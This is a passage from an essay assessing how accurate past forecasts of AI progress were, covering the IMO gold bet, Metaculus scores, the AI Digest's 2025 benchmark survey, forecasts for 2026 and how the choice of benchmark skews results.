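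Christiano promised Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit if the medal came, which corresponds to a factor of two. If one person gives an event 16 per cent and another gives it 8, its occurrence doubles the odds that the first person has the better picture. That doubling doesn't make 16 per cent a good forecast. Both men thought the medal would probably not come in time, and if it did, a Brier score would penalise them by similar amounts, 0.71 and 0.85.

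In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced scores of 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems had solved the same five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had objected in advance to a rule in an existing Olympiad challenge that required the program to be open source before the contest began. Neither system would have qualified under that rule. The terms Christiano recorded required only that the program exist before the contest and work within its time limits.

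All the forecasts from 2022 were therefore low: 2.3 per cent from the superforecasters, under 8 from Christiano, 8.6 from the AI experts and over 16 from Yudkowsky. Events with an 8 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone proves little. But the tournament's forecasters had also underestimated every language-model benchmark in it, and a year earlier Google DeepMind's system had come within one point of gold, though it took up to three days on some problems.

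Later forecasters had more evidence but were still unsure. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45 per cent at some point after September 2024. On the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), the median forecast from 286 people was 12 June 2026, recorded some time before OpenAI's and Google's medals. That question required an open-source system, so the forecast can't be compared directly with those results.

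The medal also depended on how hard the year's problems were. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than those AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A second very hard problem could have postponed the gold to 2026. Still, hardly anyone had expected three years earlier that AI systems would be able to win gold in 2025, even with medium-hard problems.

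### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Critics claimed that Metaculus's AI forecasts were close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of questions. In 2023 Metaculus replied with an analysis of all its resolved AI questions. About 2,000 users had made about 10,500 forecasts on the 64 yes-or-no questions. Their combined forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 100 per cent, scored 0.182.

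Even a forecaster with perfect judgement can't expect to score well on uncertain questions, so a score of 0.207 may be better than its small lead over 0.25 suggests. Suppose an event truly has a 40 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 40 per cent will score 0.36 if it happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.24. Metaculus simulated outcomes as if its combined forecasts were exactly right, and nearly a quarter of the simulations produced a score worse than 0.207.

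The site did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates, which it scored by averaging the Brier scores of every statement of the form "the answer will be at most this much". The combined forecast scored 0.096, a 44 per cent improvement on the 0.172 from treating every answer in the allowed range as equally likely. The improvement on the yes-or-no questions was 17 per cent.

These figures show that the forecasts contain information, but they don't show whether the users expected too much or too little. The questions cover laws, funding and export bans as well as what machines can do. One reader pointed out that Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result and asked for the data. The author directed him to the site's public interface.

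### One year ahead: forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the conference authors in the researcher surveys did. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

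The last column of the table estimates how early or late each score reached the median forecast, assuming it rose (or would keep rising) at its average 2025 pace. The starting scores include results for OpenAI's o3 model that were published during the survey, so some respondents based their forecasts on older, lower scores.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Rough timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
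| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | less than a month early |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | less than a month early |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | three months early |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | five months early |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | nine months late |

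This is a much better record than that of the 2021 contest. The near-perfect forecast on RE-Bench was partly luck, since the final score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some of the other leading models. The largest error, on Cybench, arose partly because many forecasters thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill, since those would invite scrutiny.

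SWE-bench was the only benchmark the forecasters overestimated. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were to blame, citing error rates of 5 to 10 per cent. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. With about 82 faulty problems, a model that had not seen the answers could score only roughly 84 per cent, so the forecast of 88 per cent may have been impossible for it to reach.

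Forecasters did worse on how dangerous and profitable AI would become. OpenAI rated its models for several kinds of risk, and the median forecasts gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

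The survey's respondents expected HLMI within a few years, but they still underestimated AI companies' revenue. They forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying their expected growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the error explains only around 40 per cent of the gap.

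### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score at the end of 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14 per cent, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers recorded a score of 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

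The size of this error is uncertain, because the benchmark changes its problems regularly and GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. A later set could be harder, although the score counted for the question will be at least 33 per cent. One reader noted that the set had only 15 hard problems. When the survey went out, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two that no earlier model could solve. Each extra solution adds nearly seven percentage points, and luck could easily account for two extra solutions.

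In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the best AI model's time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

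The experts' figure implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or a doubling about every seven months. METR estimated the same rate when it introduced the measure in March 2025. But METR's data for 2024 and after already suggested a doubling about every four months, which would give more than six hours by the end of 2026. Like the people who used handicap stones to forecast the Go milestone, the panel had to choose which period of past data to extrapolate from.

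Faster trends also surprised forecasters who had expected more rapid progress. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published her own forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. By early March her time-horizon forecast looked clearly too conservative, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That summer she also decided AI had disproved her forecast about getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

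### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is the clearest recent example of a forecast that was too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. They later revised this to "more like 75%".

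For example, the scenario has AI systems outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until about March 2028, and at 75 per cent it would happen in late 2027. The shorter-range forecasts were also too high. The forecast for agents on SWE-bench Verified was 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9 per cent. The forecast for OSWorld was 65 per cent by mid-2025, which systems passed later that year.

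A scenario describes one possible path and its dates needn't be medians, so most of this delay is not an error in the sense used for other forecasts. Lifland's median for general AI was around 2031, years after the events he helped to describe. The authors graded their own scenario, but their conclusion that it had predicted too fast a pace is hardly self-serving. The scenario was still much closer to the actual pace of progress in 2025 than most experts' forecasts had been to the pace in 2022.

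Forecasts about the use and acceptance of technology have more often been too early. The AI Digest's forecasters expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Musk was selling the cars, so his forecast is poor evidence of what neutral experts believed, but it was too early, like those for laundry and LEGO.

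One of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest measured how accurately an image classifier could label small pictures that had been altered slightly to fool it. Forecasters expected 70.4 per cent accuracy by June 2022, and the actual score fell somewhat short. Steinhardt found it worrying that abilities had advanced faster than forecast and robustness more slowly.

### Experts, superforecasters and enthusiasts

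The 2022 tournament gives the most direct comparison between experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. The experts gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes, but the climate questions suggest that this was due to something other than their knowledge of AI.

Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but in their case this made them less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the outcome was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields may expect more of their own technology, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when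 that technology advances quickly.

Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which makes them less likely to be swayed by exciting stories but slow to predict a break with the past. They seem to have adjusted since 2022. In the panel's 2026 survey, they expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters and experts forecast similar progress on most of the panel's questions, but when they differ, the experts still tend to expect more.

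People who follow AI closely, but aren't necessarily established researchers, have the best record on benchmarks. Metaculus did best in Steinhardt's comparison for 2023, and the AI Digest's forecasters were close on most scores for 2025. But those forecasts looked only a year ahead, while the tournament's looked up to three. The AI Digest's respondents had also seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT. Nobody asked the superforecasters of 2022 the same questions in 2025, so the better results may reflect an easier task rather than better forecasters.

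Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

How seriously people take the exercise probably matters more. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, based on casual conversations, that AI researchers would have done even worse than paid forecasters. A year later he found that experts who had to write down probabilities, for a modest reward, did better than the superforecasters. The best-informed people may not answer at all. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's result, months before the public did.

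### Does the choice of benchmark favour early arrival?

Tournament organisers need tests with room for improvement, so they tend to choose new benchmarks on which current systems do badly. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because machines were so far from solving it. A low score makes people cautious, but it also leaves room for large jumps. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its release.

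Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a system starts at 5 per cent and its ratio of right to wrong answers quadruples every year. It scores 17, 46, 77 and 93 per cent in the next four years. Extending the first year's gain of 12 points in a straight line gives a forecast of about 30 per cent for the second year, which is 16 points too low. Extending the gain of 31 points between the second and third years gives an impossible 108 per cent for the fourth.

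The forecasts for 2025 fit this pattern. Forecasters were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 25 and 35 per cent, and too high on SWE-bench, which started at 72 per cent. But they were right about FrontierMath, which also started low, and five benchmarks are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally. If it does, a tournament that includes only tests with low starting scores will record more milestones arriving earlier than forecast than one that also includes half-solved tests.

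Attention to a benchmark has a similar effect. Once laboratories advertise their results on one, they assign staff to improve them. Epoch AI mentions that some people's whole job is to do this for SWE-bench, whereas Angry Birds got no such attention. Forecasting questions are also usually about the best score by any system. That record can only rise, and when many laboratories make many attempts, it partly reflects luck.

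Part of the effect is forecasting error, because people could have allowed for the money and staff that a popular benchmark attracts. But the effect also limits how far the results apply to other tasks. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems that give quick feedback, while real AI research involves large bodies of code and many jobs at once. A forecaster who correctly predicts progress on the benchmark can still misjudge when a machine will do the work that the benchmark is meant to represent.

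Revenue is a useful check on the benchmark results because no one picked it for being hard and a company can't raise it by training on the answers. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue by more than they underestimated any benchmark in the survey, so benchmark choice can't explain every surprise of recent years. However, revenue is only one measure, from one unusually good year for AI companies, and investment and marketing can raise it too.
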